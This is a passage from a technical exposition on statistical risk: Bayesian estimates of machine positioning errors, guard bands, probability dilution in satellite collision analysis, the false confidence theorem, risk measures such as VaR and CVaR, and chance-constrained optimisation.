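The remaining variance around this estimate is 1.44 × 0.81/2.25 = 0.518 µm², which gives a standard deviation of 0.72 µm. The limit is 0.4 µm, or 0.56 standard deviations, above the estimate, so the move had about a 29% chance of breaking the limit.

This applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new data. The distribution before the data arrive is the prior, and the updated one is the posterior. Here the prior is the machine's own record on medium, so the 29% is an ordinary frequency. About 29% of all medium moves with a reading of 10.5 µm break the limit.

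An operator who ignored that record and used only the reading and the gauge's precision would centre the bell curve on 10.5 µm, with a standard deviation of 0.9 µm, and calculate a 71% probability of a violation. An operator who mistook the reading for the outcome would be certain of a violation. When the record is included, the reading has to reach about 11.1 µm before a violation is more likely than not. A move measured at 9.9 µm, inside the limit, still has a probability of about 14% of having broken it.

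### Guard bands and the two kinds of wrong verdict

Inspectors face this problem every day, and metrologists have a standard treatment of it in a JCGM guide. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) reproduces the guide in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), and JCGM (2023) still lists it as its part on conformity assessment.

The simplest rule is to accept an item whenever its reading is within the limit. According to the guide, this can be wrong up to half the time when the reading is very close to the limit. The guide's remedy is a guard band, a strip between the limit and the highest reading the inspector will accept. The guard band allows for error in the gauge, unlike the margin of a setting, which allows for variation in the machine.

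A guard band lowers the risk of one error but raises the risk of another. Consumer's risk is the probability of accepting an item that violates the limit, and producer's risk is the probability of rejecting one that meets it. Each is named for the party that usually bears the loss. The guide distinguishes the risk for a particular item, given its reading, from the "global" risk for an item picked at random from production, which depends on the process as well as the gauge.

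The default rule in ISO 14253-1 sets the guard band at twice the standard measurement uncertainty. For the operator's gauge that is 1.8 µm, so the highest acceptable reading is 8.2 µm. For someone who knows nothing about the process, any item accepted under this rule has at most a 2.3% probability of being bad. The table shows the results for 1,000 moves on medium, of which 48 actually break the limit.

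| Highest accepted reading | Bad moves accepted | Good moves rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 µm (no guard band) | 15 | 58 |
| 8.2 µm (twice the gauge's standard deviation) | 0.4 | 400 |
| 7.0 µm (twice the total standard deviation) | almost none | 700 |

An inspector who mistakes the whole 1.5 µm spread for gauge error gets the result in the last row, and one who makes the opposite mistake of assuming the gauge is perfect gets the result in the first. Even the correct two-sigma rule rejects many good parts here, because the gauge error is large compared with the distance between the machine's average and the limit.

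The guard band sometimes belongs on the other side of the limit. In the guide's example, police radar measures speed with a standard uncertainty of 2%, and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h before issuing a ticket. They should therefore issue tickets only for readings of 107 km/h or more. The guide treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences, and leaves it to the people who bear those consequences.

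### Why worse tracking makes satellites look safer

An operator who mistakes measurement error for real variation becomes too cautious with the positioning machine but not cautious enough with satellites.

When two satellites are due to pass each other, analysts use tracking data to estimate D, the distance between them at closest approach. They work in the plane perpendicular to the relative motion, where the satellites collide if the true miss distance is less than R, their combined radius. The tracking error has a standard deviation of S in each direction. The usual calculation centres a two-dimensional normal distribution with standard deviation S on the estimated position, and takes the share of it that lies within R of a direct hit as the probability of collision.

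Balch and colleagues illustrate the result with an estimated miss of five times the combined radius, or 25 m for objects with a combined radius of 5 m.

| Standard deviation of tracking error | Computed probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 8 m | 0.21% |
| 17.5 m | 1.5% |
| 100 m | 0.12% |
| 800 m | 0.002% |

As the data get worse, the probability first rises, as expected, and then falls, so the worst data give the most reassuring figure. Analysts call this probability dilution.

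If every distance is measured in standard deviations, the collision zone is a disc of radius R/S whose centre lies D/S from the peak of the probability density. As S grows, the disc shrinks and moves towards the peak, where the density is higher. At first the higher density outweighs the smaller area, so the collision probability rises. Near the peak the density is almost flat, so moving closer adds little, while the disc's area keeps shrinking in proportion to 1/S², and the collision probability falls. The same would happen with other distributions, because two satellites always occupy a limited region of space, and a wide enough spread puts nearly all of the probability outside it.

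The computed probability of an asteroid impact follows the same curve in reverse. It often rises before it falls, as astronomers collect observations and the uncertainty shrinks. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) gives the asteroid 2024 YR4 as a recent example.

The arithmetic of dilution is correct, and in some situations it also gives the right answer. Balch and colleagues describe two satellites that are certain to collide, one of which is tumbling and has a thruster that its operator can barely control. Firing the thruster pushes the satellite by a random amount in a random direction. A push with a larger variance makes a collision less likely, because the satellite moves and almost anywhere else is safe. Recomputing the orbits from worse data lowers the calculated probability too, but it does not move either satellite. The formula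 is the same in both cases, but the thruster's spread is process noise and the tracking spread is measurement error.

Tracking error therefore limits how high the computed collision probability can be. If the error is ten times the combined radius of the two objects, the computed probability cannot exceed 0.5%, even when the best estimate is a direct hit. Ratios above ten are normal, because tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres and satellites are only metres across.

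### Can a low threshold compensate?

Satellite operators know that calculated collision probabilities come out small, so some act on low values. NASA's Goddard centre, for example, uses a threshold of 0.00044. Balch and colleagues calculated how often this threshold would flag two satellites on course for a direct hit. It would flag 91.2% of such encounters as high risk when the tracking error is ten times the satellites' combined radius, 64.8% when it is twenty times, and none when it is more than about 34 times.

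A short approximation explains these numbers. When S is much larger than R, the hill is nearly flat across the disc, so the computed probability is close to the disc's area times the height of the hill there:

computed probability ≈ (R²/2S²) × e^(−D²/2S²)

If the satellites are on course for a direct hit, the estimated miss D consists entirely of tracking error. The chance that tracking error produces an estimate of D or more is e^(−D²/2S²), which is the second factor in the formula. That factor is therefore equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, as the tail probability of a continuous quantity always is. The operator raises an alarm when the computed probability reaches a threshold t, which requires the factor to be at least 2t(S/R)². The chance of an alarm is

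1 − 2t(S/R)²

With t = 0.00044, this gives 1 − 0.088 = 0.912 at a ratio of 10, 0.648 at 20, and zero near 34. For a combined radius of 5 m, a ratio of 34 means a tracking error of about 170 m. Until the error drops below that, no estimate, however close, can trigger the alarm.

Lowering the threshold moves the cut-off but does not remove it. An operator would need a different threshold for each encounter to keep the detection rate the same, because object size and tracking error differ from pair to pair.

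### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues argue that satellites are one instance of a general defect. Call the fixed unknown quantity θ, and consider any method that turns data into a probability distribution for θ. The method suffers from false confidence if some false statement about θ is nearly sure to receive a high probability. Their theorem covers every method whose distributions have a density with a finite peak, which includes most Bayesian posteriors in practical use:

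*For any true value θ, and any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ and to which the method will, with probability at least p, assign a probability of at least 1 − α.*

To prove this, let η be large enough that the density's peak, whose height depends on the data, stays below η with probability at least p. Let B be a small region of volume α/η around the true value θ, and let A be everything outside B. Whenever the peak is below η, the probability inside B is at most its volume times η, which is α. The statement "θ is in A" is false, yet it then receives a probability of at least 1 − α.

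Suppose the positioning machine's long-run average on medium is exactly 8 µm, and the operator estimates it from 100 readings, with a standard error of 0.15 µm and no prior preference for any value. The resulting bell curve has a peak height of about 2.66 per µm, so an interval of width 0.05/2.66 = 0.019 µm never holds more than 5% of the probability. Whatever the readings are, the operator therefore assigns at least 95% probability to the false statement that the average lies outside the range from 7.991 to 8.009 µm. More readings would make the curve taller, and the same would then happen with a narrower interval.

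This false confidence is harmless because it makes no practical difference whether the average is within a hundredth of a micrometre of 8. A satellite collision also corresponds to a region that is tiny compared with the uncertainty, but analysts need to know whether the satellites will collide. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts must check, case by case, whether the affected statements matter in practice. False confidence is most likely to be a practical problem when failure occupies a small closed region.

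They trace the defect to the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its denial must add up to 1. Under this rule, data too poor to support "these satellites will collide" automatically support "they will not". Martin (2019), who also worked on the satellite paper, develops the alternative in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, where an analyst with poor data can assign little belief to either statement. Martin also requires validity, which means that the chance of assigning a belief of 1 − α or more to a false statement must be at most α.

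Ordinary confidence regions, which contain the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, meet this requirement. A 99% confidence region supports a statement only if the statement holds everywhere inside the region. A false statement can therefore gain support only when the region misses the true value, which happens at most 1% of the time. Balch and colleagues propose drawing an ellipsoid of four standard deviations around each satellite's estimated position and moving a satellite whenever the two ellipsoids overlap. Over many encounters, collisions would occur at a rate of at most 0.227%, provided that the tracking errors are normally distributed and unbiased. Worse data make the ellipsoids larger, so poor tracking never makes an encounter look safer.

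### The Bayesian reply

Balch and colleagues conclude that, on assigning probabilities to fixed quantities, "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong". The theorem supports a narrower claim, and Bayesians can respond to it in several ways.

The detection rates above measure how often the operator would notice a collision that is going to happen. A posterior probability measures how many of the encounters that look like this one end in a collision, and very few do. Carpenter and colleagues compare the area of the collision disc with the area that analysts screen for close approaches, and get a ratio that is often around one in a million. The 0.002% computed from the worst data in the table is about twenty times that starting probability. It can be a fair estimate of the odds, but the operator is wrong to read it as evidence of safety.

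That defence depends on the prior. The usual calculation amounts to Bayes' theorem with a flat prior, under which every miss distance vector in an infinite plane is equally plausible. Carpenter and colleagues find this unconvincing, because analysts only examine an encounter once they have reason to think it will be close. They try limiting the flat prior to the screened area, which usually changes the result very little. They also estimate a prior from past encounters, which gives a typical miss of around 5 km, but they think this is surprisingly small and may be a numerical artefact.

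Martin agrees that anyone with genuine prior information should use it, and aims the theory at problems where there is none. For the move that read 10.5 µm, the operator's prior was a measured distribution of real moves, and using it cut the probability of a violation from 71% to 29%. Balch and colleagues acknowledge that a posterior built on that kind of prior is arguably an ordinary frequency probability. Satellite operators have no equally good record of true miss distances, so there is much less reason to treat their posterior as a frequency.

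The theorem also doesn't answer the older Bayesian objection, which the satellite paper concedes, that a method can have excellent error rates over repeated use and still give absurd answers for particular data. A sensible reading of the dispute is that a posterior probability is only as reliable as its prior, and that a guarantee about missed collisions has to come from something other than the posterior.

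### Testing the miss distance

Two papers from 2025 propose a hypothesis test meant to provide that guarantee. The analyst assumes that the satellites will collide and dismisses the encounter only if the p-value is very small. The p-value is the chance that, if the satellites were on a collision course, tracking error alone would produce an estimate at least this far from a collision.

For a direct hit with equal error in both directions, the p-value is e^(−D²/2S²), the second factor in the approximate formula for the collision probability. So

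computed probability ≈ (R²/2S²) × p-value

and the factor R²/2S² is responsible for the dilution. For the four tracking errors in the table, from 8 m to 800 m, the p-values are about 0.8%, 36%, 97% and nearly 100%. Worse data always make a collision harder to rule out. A p-value of 97% does not mean that a collision is 97% likely, only that the data give no reason to exclude one.

Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, prove that the computed collision probability never exceeds the p-value of their version of the test. When the estimated position is outside the collision disc, the line tangent to the disc at its most plausible point separates the estimated position from the whole disc. The p-value is the share of the probability distribution around the estimated position that lies beyond that line,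 and the collision probability is only the share inside the disc.

Carpenter and colleagues simulated 10,000 tracking estimates for objects on course for a direct hit, with a combined radius of 10 m and a tracking error of 100 m. In 2% of them, the computed collision probability fell below 0.0001, a common threshold for dismissing an encounter. An operator who thought this threshold meant missing one collision in 10,000 would underestimate the rate of missed collisions in this case by a factor of 200.

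They then altered the data from 19,317 real encounters to create one collision and one near miss from each. Both methods distinguished wide near misses from collisions satisfactorily. When the near misses were close, using the p-value detected more collisions for the same number of false alarms. But half of the test cases were collisions, whereas almost no encounters in orbit are.

The main difficulty with the test is that collisions are rare. Carpenter and colleagues count one collision, between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 in 2009, as a missed detection, although dozens of close approaches occur every day in low Earth orbit. Each false alarm uses staff time and fuel and interrupts the satellite's work, and an operator might face hundreds of them a year. False alarms correspond to the producer's risk in inspection, and the ellipsoid rule, like a guard band, produces more of them. Carpenter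 and colleagues think controlling false alarms is often a greater concern than avoiding missed detections.

Elkantassi and colleagues compared how many alarms the two methods raised on about 75,000 encounters from NASA's records, using the data available roughly 12 hours before the closest approach. The usual collision probability reached 0.0001 in 315 encounters. The p-value reached 0.0001 in 11,576, including all 315. Raising the p-value's threshold to 0.1 cut the alarms to 5,246 but missed 79 of the encounters that the usual method flags. None of the encounters ended in a collision, so we cannot tell from these data which method was right about those 79.

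The two thresholds can differ. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that a p-value threshold of about 1% would give roughly the error rates that operators seem to intend when they use 0.0001 for the collision probability. They also want a much larger trial on historical encounters before anyone relies on the test.

Better tracking helps more than any choice of threshold. When Elkantassi and colleagues reduced every tracking error in the records to a tenth of its size, the number of encounters with a p-value of at least 0.0001 fell from 11,576 to 1,791. Operators who have a few days to decide whether to move can often get some of that improvement by collecting more observations first.

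## Measures of risk and the parameter in each

Once the operator of the positioning machine knows the true distribution of the peak error, they still have to compare it with a single limit of 10 µm. A risk measure turns a distribution of costs into one number, which is higher for worse distributions. A cost here is any outcome that is better when smaller, such as peak error. We write ρ(Z) for the risk of a cost Z.

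### Five measures and their parameters

The simplest way to allow for spread is to add a penalty for it to the mean:

ρ(Z) = mean of Z + λ × variance of Z

Wang and Chapman trace this mean-variance measure to Harry Markowitz's work on investment portfolios in the 1950s. Only the mean counts when the weight λ is zero, but a very large weight leaves only the variance, so the measure favours the setting with the least variation even if its results are consistently bad. The medium setting has a mean of 8.0 µm and a variance of 1.44 µm², so a weight of 1 gives 9.44 µm. The weight depends on the units, so an operator who switched from micrometres to millimetres would have to multiply it by 1,000 to get the same answer.

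Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest level that the cost exceeds with probability no greater than α. At α = 50% it is the median, and as α falls towards zero it rises to the worst case. On medium, the 5% VaR is 8.0 + 1.645 × 1.2 = 9.97 µm, which passes. Requiring the VaR to be within a limit is the same as requiring that the cost exceed that limit with probability at most α. VaR comes from finance, where it is the industry standard, according to Föllmer and Weber's survey *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (2015).

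Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 100% it is the mean, and as α falls towards zero it too approaches the worst case. For a bell curve, the average of the worst 5% lies 2.063 standard deviations above the mean, so on medium the CVaR is 8.0 + 2.063 × 1.2 = 10.48 µm, which fails. Insurers and optimisation specialists already used similar tail averages when Rockafellar and Uryasev found a practical way to minimise CVaR (*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, 1999).

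The entropic measure, which many control engineers know as exponential utility, is

ρ(Z) = (1/γ) × ln(average of e^(γZ))

The entropic risk measure of an uncertain cost Z is the certain cost that a person who scores each outcome z as e^(γz) would find equally bad. With γ = 2 per µm, each extra micrometre multiplies the score by about 7.4, so the bad moves dominate the average. The measure approaches the mean as γ approaches zero and the worst case as γ grows without limit. For normally distributed costs it equals the mean plus γ/2 times the variance, so γ = 2 gives 9.44 µm on medium, the same as a variance weight of 1. The measure has no finite value when extreme costs are so common that the average of e^(γZ) diverges. Its theory goes back to a result Bruno de Finetti published in 1931.

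The worst-case measure is the largest value the cost can take. It has no parameter, but a bell curve has no largest value, so somebody has to choose a bound. If the operator assumes that the peak error is never more than three standard deviations from its mean, the worst case on medium is 11.6 µm.

| Measure | Parameter | Least cautious | Most cautious | Medium setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance | weight λ | λ = 0: mean | λ → ∞: variance alone | 9.44 µm (λ = 1) |
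| VaR | tail probability α | α = 50%: median | α → 0: worst case | 9.97 µm (α = 5%) |
| CVaR | tail fraction α | α = 100%: mean | α → 0: worst case | 10.48 µm (α = 5%) |
| Entropic | coefficient γ | γ → 0: mean | γ → ∞: worst case | 9.44 µm (γ = 2) |
| Worst case | none, but needs a bound | – | – | 11.6 µm (three standard deviations) |

Switching from VaR to CVaR while keeping the 5% level makes the rule stricter, because for any normal distribution the 5% VaR is about equal to the CVaR with a 12.5% tail. The medium setting, which fails the CVaR limit with a 5% tail, would pass it with a 12.5% tail.

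The choice of measure often matters little when losses follow a bell curve. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that, in this case, the portfolio with the smallest variance for a required average return also has the smallest VaR and CVaR. They used this result as a benchmark for their method, with a portfolio of large American shares, small American shares and government bonds. The best portfolio had an average monthly return of 1.1% and a standard deviation of about 6.2%, which implies a 5% VaR of about 9.0% and a CVaR of about 11.6%. The measures can rank choices differently when distributions are lopsided or have heavy tails.

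### How bad is a violation?

VaR does not depend on how large the errors beyond it are. On the medium setting, 4.8% of moves exceed the 10 µm limit, mostly by less than a micrometre. If a fault made all those moves stray by 100 µm instead, the VaR would still be 9.97 µm and the setting would still pass, but the CVaR would rise from 10.48 to about 96 µm.

*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives a starker example. One controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another has a cost of 1, 1.99 or 10 billion, with the same probabilities. At a tail probability of 30%, the VaR is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so minimising VaR selects the controller with a 20% chance of a cost of 10 billion.

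Whether it matters how far a part exceeds the limit depends on the consequences. If every part outside the limit is scrapped, a part that is 1 µm over costs as much as one that is 90 µm over, and the operator only needs to know how often parts exceed the limit. Majumdar and Pavone likewise think that limits on probability suit yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not costs that vary in size. If a large error could break the tool, the operator has a reason to use CVaR.

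### Finding CVaR by minimisation

By its definition, CVaR seems to require finding the VaR first and then averaging everything beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that a single minimisation gives both:

CVaR = the minimum over s of [ s + (1/α) × average of max(Z − s, 0) ]

Here s is a trial threshold, and max(Z − s, 0) is the amount by which the cost exceeds it, or zero if it does not. Raising s by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and lowers the second by that amount times P(Z > s)/α, because only costs above s are affected. The two effects cancel when P(Z > s) = α, which is when s equals the VaR. The formula then gives the VaR plus the average excess over it in the worst fraction α of outcomes, which is the average cost in that fraction.

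Suppose ten moves have peak errors of 6.2, 6.9, 7.2, 7.6, 7.9, 8.1, 8.4, 8.8, 9.3 and 10.1 µm, and the operator wants the CVaR for the worst 20%. A threshold of 8.0 gives 10.35 and a threshold of 10.0 gives 10.05. Any threshold from 8.8 to 9.3 gives the minimum, 9.7, which is the average of the two worst moves. The lower end of that range, 8.8, is the VaR.

The formula is most useful when the setting has not yet been chosen, because minimising over the setting and the threshold together gives the setting with the smallest CVaR. If the cost is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the setting, the combined problem is convex too, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. With a finite list of scenarios and costs that are linear in the decision, the problem becomes a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. VaR calculated from scenarios can have many local minima.

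The 1999 paper assumes that costs vary continuously. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends CVaR to costs that take discrete values, as in any finite list of scenarios.

### The coherence axioms

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". The table gives them for costs.

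| Property | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | if Z₁ ≤ Z₂ in every case, then ρ(Z₁) ≤ ρ(Z₂) | A cost that is never higher is never riskier. |
| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | A certain extra cost raises the risk by exactly that cost. |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(βZ) = β × ρ(Z) for β ≥ 0 | Doubling every cost doubles the risk. |
| Subadditivity | ρ(Z₁ + Z₂) ≤ ρ(Z₁) + ρ(Z₂) | Combining two costs creates no extra risk. |

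CVaR and the worst case have all four properties. VaR lacks subadditivity, so it can rate a diversified investment as riskier than a concentrated one. Suppose an investor can lend 100 dollars to one borrower or 50 dollars to each of two. Each borrower has a 4% chance of defaulting, independently of the other, and a default loses the whole loan. The single loan has a 5% VaR of zero, because the chance of a loss is only 4%. With two loans, the chance of at least one default is 1 − 0.96² ≈ 7.8%, so the VaR rises to 50 dollars. Yet splitting the money cuts the chance of losing all 100 dollars from 4% to 0.16%.

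CVaR gives the opposite ranking. For the single loan, the worst 5% of cases are the 4% with a loss of 100 dollars and another 1% with no loss, so the average loss is 80 dollars. For the split loans, the average is 51.60 dollars. VaR's failure does not affect the positioning machine as long as its errors are normally distributed, because VaR is subadditive for jointly normal costs at any tail probability up to 50%.

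The entropic measure is not positively homogeneous. In Wang and Chapman's example, a cost is 1 with probability 20% and 2 with probability 80%. With γ = 1, its entropic risk is about 1.87, but the risk of twice the cost is 3.81, which is more than double. The entropic measure is also not subadditive, though Föllmer and Weber note that when two costs are independent, the risk of their sum equals the sum of their risks.

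### Where variance goes wrong

The mean-variance measure has only one of the four properties, translation invariance. (Majumdar and Pavone list it as lacking that one too, but a certain extra cost raises the mean by its own amount and leaves the variance alone.) The most serious failure is of monotonicity. In an example that Majumdar and Pavone adapt from the finance literature, four disturbances are equally likely, and two controllers have these costs:

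| | Disturbance 1 | Disturbance 2 | Disturbance 3 | Disturbance 4 | Mean | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Controller B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.75 | 0.69 | 3.44 |

Controllers A and B differ only under the first disturbance, where A does better. B still has the lower score with a weight of 1, because A's better result increases its variance by more than it lowers its mean.

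Variance cannot tell good surprises from bad ones. Wang and Chapman therefore consider it unsuitable for flood levels, where water below the average does little harm and water above it may do a lot. One alternative is the mean-upper-semideviation, which counts only the deviations above the mean:

ρ(Z) = mean of Z + λ × √(average of max(Z − mean, 0)²)

This measure is coherent for weights between 0 and 1. With a weight of 1, it gives 3.29 for controller A and 3.39 for B, which is the right order. The variance-based measure's monotonicity problem does not arise when costs follow bell curves, because if one bell-curve cost is never higher than another, the two must have the same variance. A small variance weight also makes such reversals less likely, so the variance-based measure remains usable for small, roughly symmetric variation.

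### Do robots need coherent measures?

Majumdar and Pavone argue that a risk measure for robots should satisfy certain axioms, at least for high-level decisions. Most work in robotics had used either the average cost or the worst case. They write that a passenger would not be reassured to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average, while a car that had to rule out every crash would never leave the garage. To explain the axioms, they imagine an agency that licenses robots and demands a deposit ρ(Z) to cover the costs Z that a robot might cause. A robot that always costs more than another should not need a smaller deposit, which is monotonicity. Two robots working as a pair should not need a larger deposit than the sum of their separate deposits, since one can compensate when the other fails. This is subadditivity.

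Law invariance and comonotone additivity are two further axioms that can be added to the four coherence axioms. Law invariance means that two costs with the same distribution have the same risk. Comonotone additivity means that if two costs always rise and fall together, the risk of their sum equals the sum of their risks. Any measure that satisfies all six axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs with different tail fractions. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision moved from VaR to CVaR for market risk in 2014.

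Using a coherent measure is also a way to be cautious about the probabilities, because every such measure is the highest average cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR with a 5% tail, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as the original model does. The distribution in this set with the highest average cost puts all its probability on the worst 5% of cases, and that average is the CVaR.

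Majumdar and Pavone themselves ask whether the subadditivity axiom makes sense for low-level control. A humanoid robot may have one cost for leaning and another for looking away from its target, but it cannot do the two tasks separately, so it is unclear what the sum of their separate risks means. The axiom has a clearer meaning for machined parts. If two parts are stacked, their deviations add, and an engineer can use subadditivity to bound the risk of the stack by adding the risks of the parts.

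Föllmer and Weber question positive homogeneity because it implies that if a position is acceptable, a million times that position is acceptable too, which no bank would believe. They prefer the wider class of convex measures, which includes the entropic measure. Under a convex measure, risk need not grow in proportion to the position, but the risk of a mixture of two costs is never greater than the same mixture of their separate risks. For the peak error of one machine, scaling amounts to a change of units, so the axiom is hard to object to there.

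### The price of looking at the tail

Tail averages can be hard to estimate because they depend on the rarest data. If the operator runs medium 1,000 times with a perfect gauge, about 50 moves determine the 5% CVaR. With a bell curve, the CVaR estimate is still nearly as precise as the VaR estimate, with a standard error of about 0.09 µm compared with 0.08 µm. If the outcomes had the same standard deviation but a much heavier tail, such as that of Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the standard error would be about 0.28 µm for the CVaR and 0.11 µm for the VaR. The operator would then need about nine times as many runs to estimate the CVaR as precisely as with a bell curve.

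Föllmer and Weber describe this as a trade-off. A tiny change in the distribution usually has little effect on VaR, but it can change a convex measure by any amount if it moves a little probability far enough into the tail. This sensitivity is intended. CVaR scores as well as any convex measure can on a finer scale of robustness that they report, so the sensitivity comes from convexity and is not a weakness specific to CVaR.

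Checking a forecast is also simpler for VaR. The operator predicts that 5% of moves will exceed 9.97 µm, counts how many do, and compares. Some statisticians also want a scoring rule that on average gives the true value the best score, so that rival forecasts can be ranked. VaR has such a rule, but CVaR does not. Among coherent measures, only expectiles have one, which are like the mean but give different weights to deviations above and below. Föllmer and Weber cite researchers who dispute that a measure needs such a rule to be checked against data.

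### What measurement error does to each measure

The figures for medium so far use the machine's true standard deviation of 1.2 µm. An operator who calculates the same measures directly from single readings, which have a standard deviation of 1.5 µm, gets higher numbers.

| Measure on medium | From true outcomes | From raw readings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.00 µm | 8.00 µm |
| Mean-variance, λ = 1 | 9.44 µm | 10.25 µm |
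| VaR, 5% | 9.97 µm | 10.47 µm |
| CVaR, 5% | 10.48 µm | 11.09 µm |
| Entropic, γ = 2 | 9.44 µm | 10.25 µm |

Four of the measures pass when computed from true outcomes, but only the mean still passes when computed from raw readings. CVaR fails either way. Raw readings also raise the slow setting's CVaR from its true value of 9.48 µm to 10.09 µm, so an operator who used them would reject all three speeds.

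The mean-variance measure is the easiest to correct for measurement error. If the errors are unrelated to the outcomes, the operator subtracts λ times the variance of the gauge's error, which gives 10.25 − 0.81 = 9.44 µm. The correction depends only on the variance of the error, not on the shape of its distribution.

The entropic measure also allows subtraction, because the entropic risk of a sum of independent quantities is exactly the sum of their entropic risks. The operator calculates the entropic risk of the gauge's error, 0.81 µm at γ = 2, and subtracts it from that of the readings. The error's entropic risk depends on the shape of its distribution, but the operator can estimate it directly from repeated readings of a certified reference line. The worst case adds in the same way if the outcome and the error both have known bounds.

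Subtracting the VaR of the measurement error does not give the true VaR. The 5% VaR of the gauge's error is 1.645 × 0.9 = 1.48 µm, and 10.47 − 1.48 = 8.99 µm, which is almost a micrometre below the true figure. The subtraction assumes that bad outcomes and bad errors occur together, which is rare when the two are independent. If the outcomes and the errors are both normally distributed, the operator can subtract the variances and calculate the VaR from the result. Otherwise, the variances are not enough to determine the VaR.

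Suppose the gauge is exact on 99% of readings and wrong by 9 µm on the other 1%, too high as often as too low. The gauge's error variance is still 0.81 µm² and the machine is unchanged, but the 5% VaR of the readings falls from 10.47 µm to 10.03 µm. An operator who assumed normal distributions and multiplied that VaR's distance from the mean by 1.2/1.5 would get 9.62 µm, when the machine's actual 5% VaR is 9.97 µm.

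Measurement error can even make a VaR look lower than it is. For example, a machine might have a peak error of 8 µm on 94% of moves and 10.5 µm on the other 6%, and a gauge that is equally likely to read 1 µm too high or too low. The true 5% VaR is 10.5 µm, which is above the 10 µm limit. But half of the 10.5 µm moves read as 9.5 µm, so only 3% of readings are above the limit, and the 5% VaR of the readings is 9.5 µm, which is within it.

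This cannot happen with CVaR if the error is independent of the outcome and averages zero. Such an error spreads the distribution without moving its mean, which never lowers a convex risk measure that depends only on the distribution. The CVaR of the readings is therefore an upper bound on the true CVaR. Because CVaR is subadditive, the true value is also at least the CVaR of the readings minus that of the error. On medium, the true CVaR is between 11.09 − 1.86 = 9.24 µm and 11.09 µm, whatever the shape of the outcome distribution. The 10 µm limit falls inside that range, so the operator needs that shape to tell whether medium meets the limit, and can either recover it with two instruments or assume it.

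A constant offset is simpler. If the gauge always reads 0.5 µm low, every measure in the table is also 0.5 µm too low, because the measures are translation invariant. The operator can add the 0.5 µm back after measuring a reference line once.

Sometimes the operator can avoid the correction by recording the cause of the variation. Iwazaki, Inatsu and Takeuchi (2020), in *Mean-Variance Analysis in Bayesian Optimization under Uncertainty*, model each reading as f(x, w) + η, where x is the setting, w is a condition such as temperature that varies from run to run, and η is random observation noise. They calculate the mean and standard deviation of f over the known distribution of w, so the calculated risk excludes η. The operator then chooses how to weight the two, from the mean alone to the standard deviation alone. If an unrecorded condition such as vibration also affects the outcome, its effect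 ends up in η and the calculated risk is too low.

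## Chance constraints and how they are solved

The operator's rule that the peak error must stay within 10 µm on at least 95% of moves is a chance constraint. In general, the decision-maker chooses the settings x to

minimise f(x) subject to P(Z(x) ≤ L) ≥ 1 − ε

Here f(x) is the performance metric, Z(x) is the constraint metric, which varies from run to run, and L is the limit on Z(x). On the positioning machine, x is the speed, f is the cycle time and L is 10 µm.

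Charnes and Cooper introduced chance constraints in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) as a way to find good rules for a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), they showed that under certain conditions the planner can replace such a problem with an ordinary one that contains no random quantities.

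When a system has several limits, individual chance constraints set a risk level for each one, while a joint chance constraint requires all of them to hold on the same run with probability at least 1 − ε. For example, a machine that respects each of ten limits on 95% of moves breaks at least one limit on about 40% of moves if the violations are independent, and on 50% if they never coincide. Miller and Wagner studied the joint version in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965).

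### The equivalent for normal noise

Suppose the outcome at setting x follows a bell curve with mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x). Then

P(Z(x) ≤ L) = Φ((L − m(x)) / s(x))

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, gives a value of at most u. Because Φ rises with u, this probability is at least 1 − ε exactly when (L − m(x))/s(x) is at least z(1 − ε), the number at which Φ equals 1 − ε. Rearranging gives

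m(x) + z(1 − ε) × s(x) ≤ L

The constraint is now deterministic and requires the mean plus z(1 − ε) standard deviations to stay within the limit. The factor z(1 − ε) is 1.645 for a 5% risk level and 2.326 for 1%.

To compare methods later, suppose the operator can also run the machine at speeds between the three tested ones, and that the mean peak error varies linearly between adjacent tested speeds. With a standard deviation of 1.2 µm, the mean may be as high as 10 − 1.97 = 8.03 µm. The fastest acceptable cycle is therefore 0.999 s, slightly shorter than the medium-speed cycle.

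In many problems the outcome is a weighted sum of random quantities, with the decision-maker choosing the weights. An investor who divides money between several shares is in this position. If the random quantities are jointly normal with means μ and covariance matrix Σ, the constraint becomes

μᵀx + z(1 − ε) × √(xᵀΣx) ≤ L

Kogan and Lejeune, in *Threshold Boolean Form for Joint Probabilistic Constraints with Random Technology Matrix*, credit this result to Kataoka and to van de Panne and Popp.

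### When the acceptable settings form a convex set

The set of acceptable settings is convex if every weighted average of two acceptable settings is also acceptable. If the cost is convex too, every local minimum is also a global minimum.

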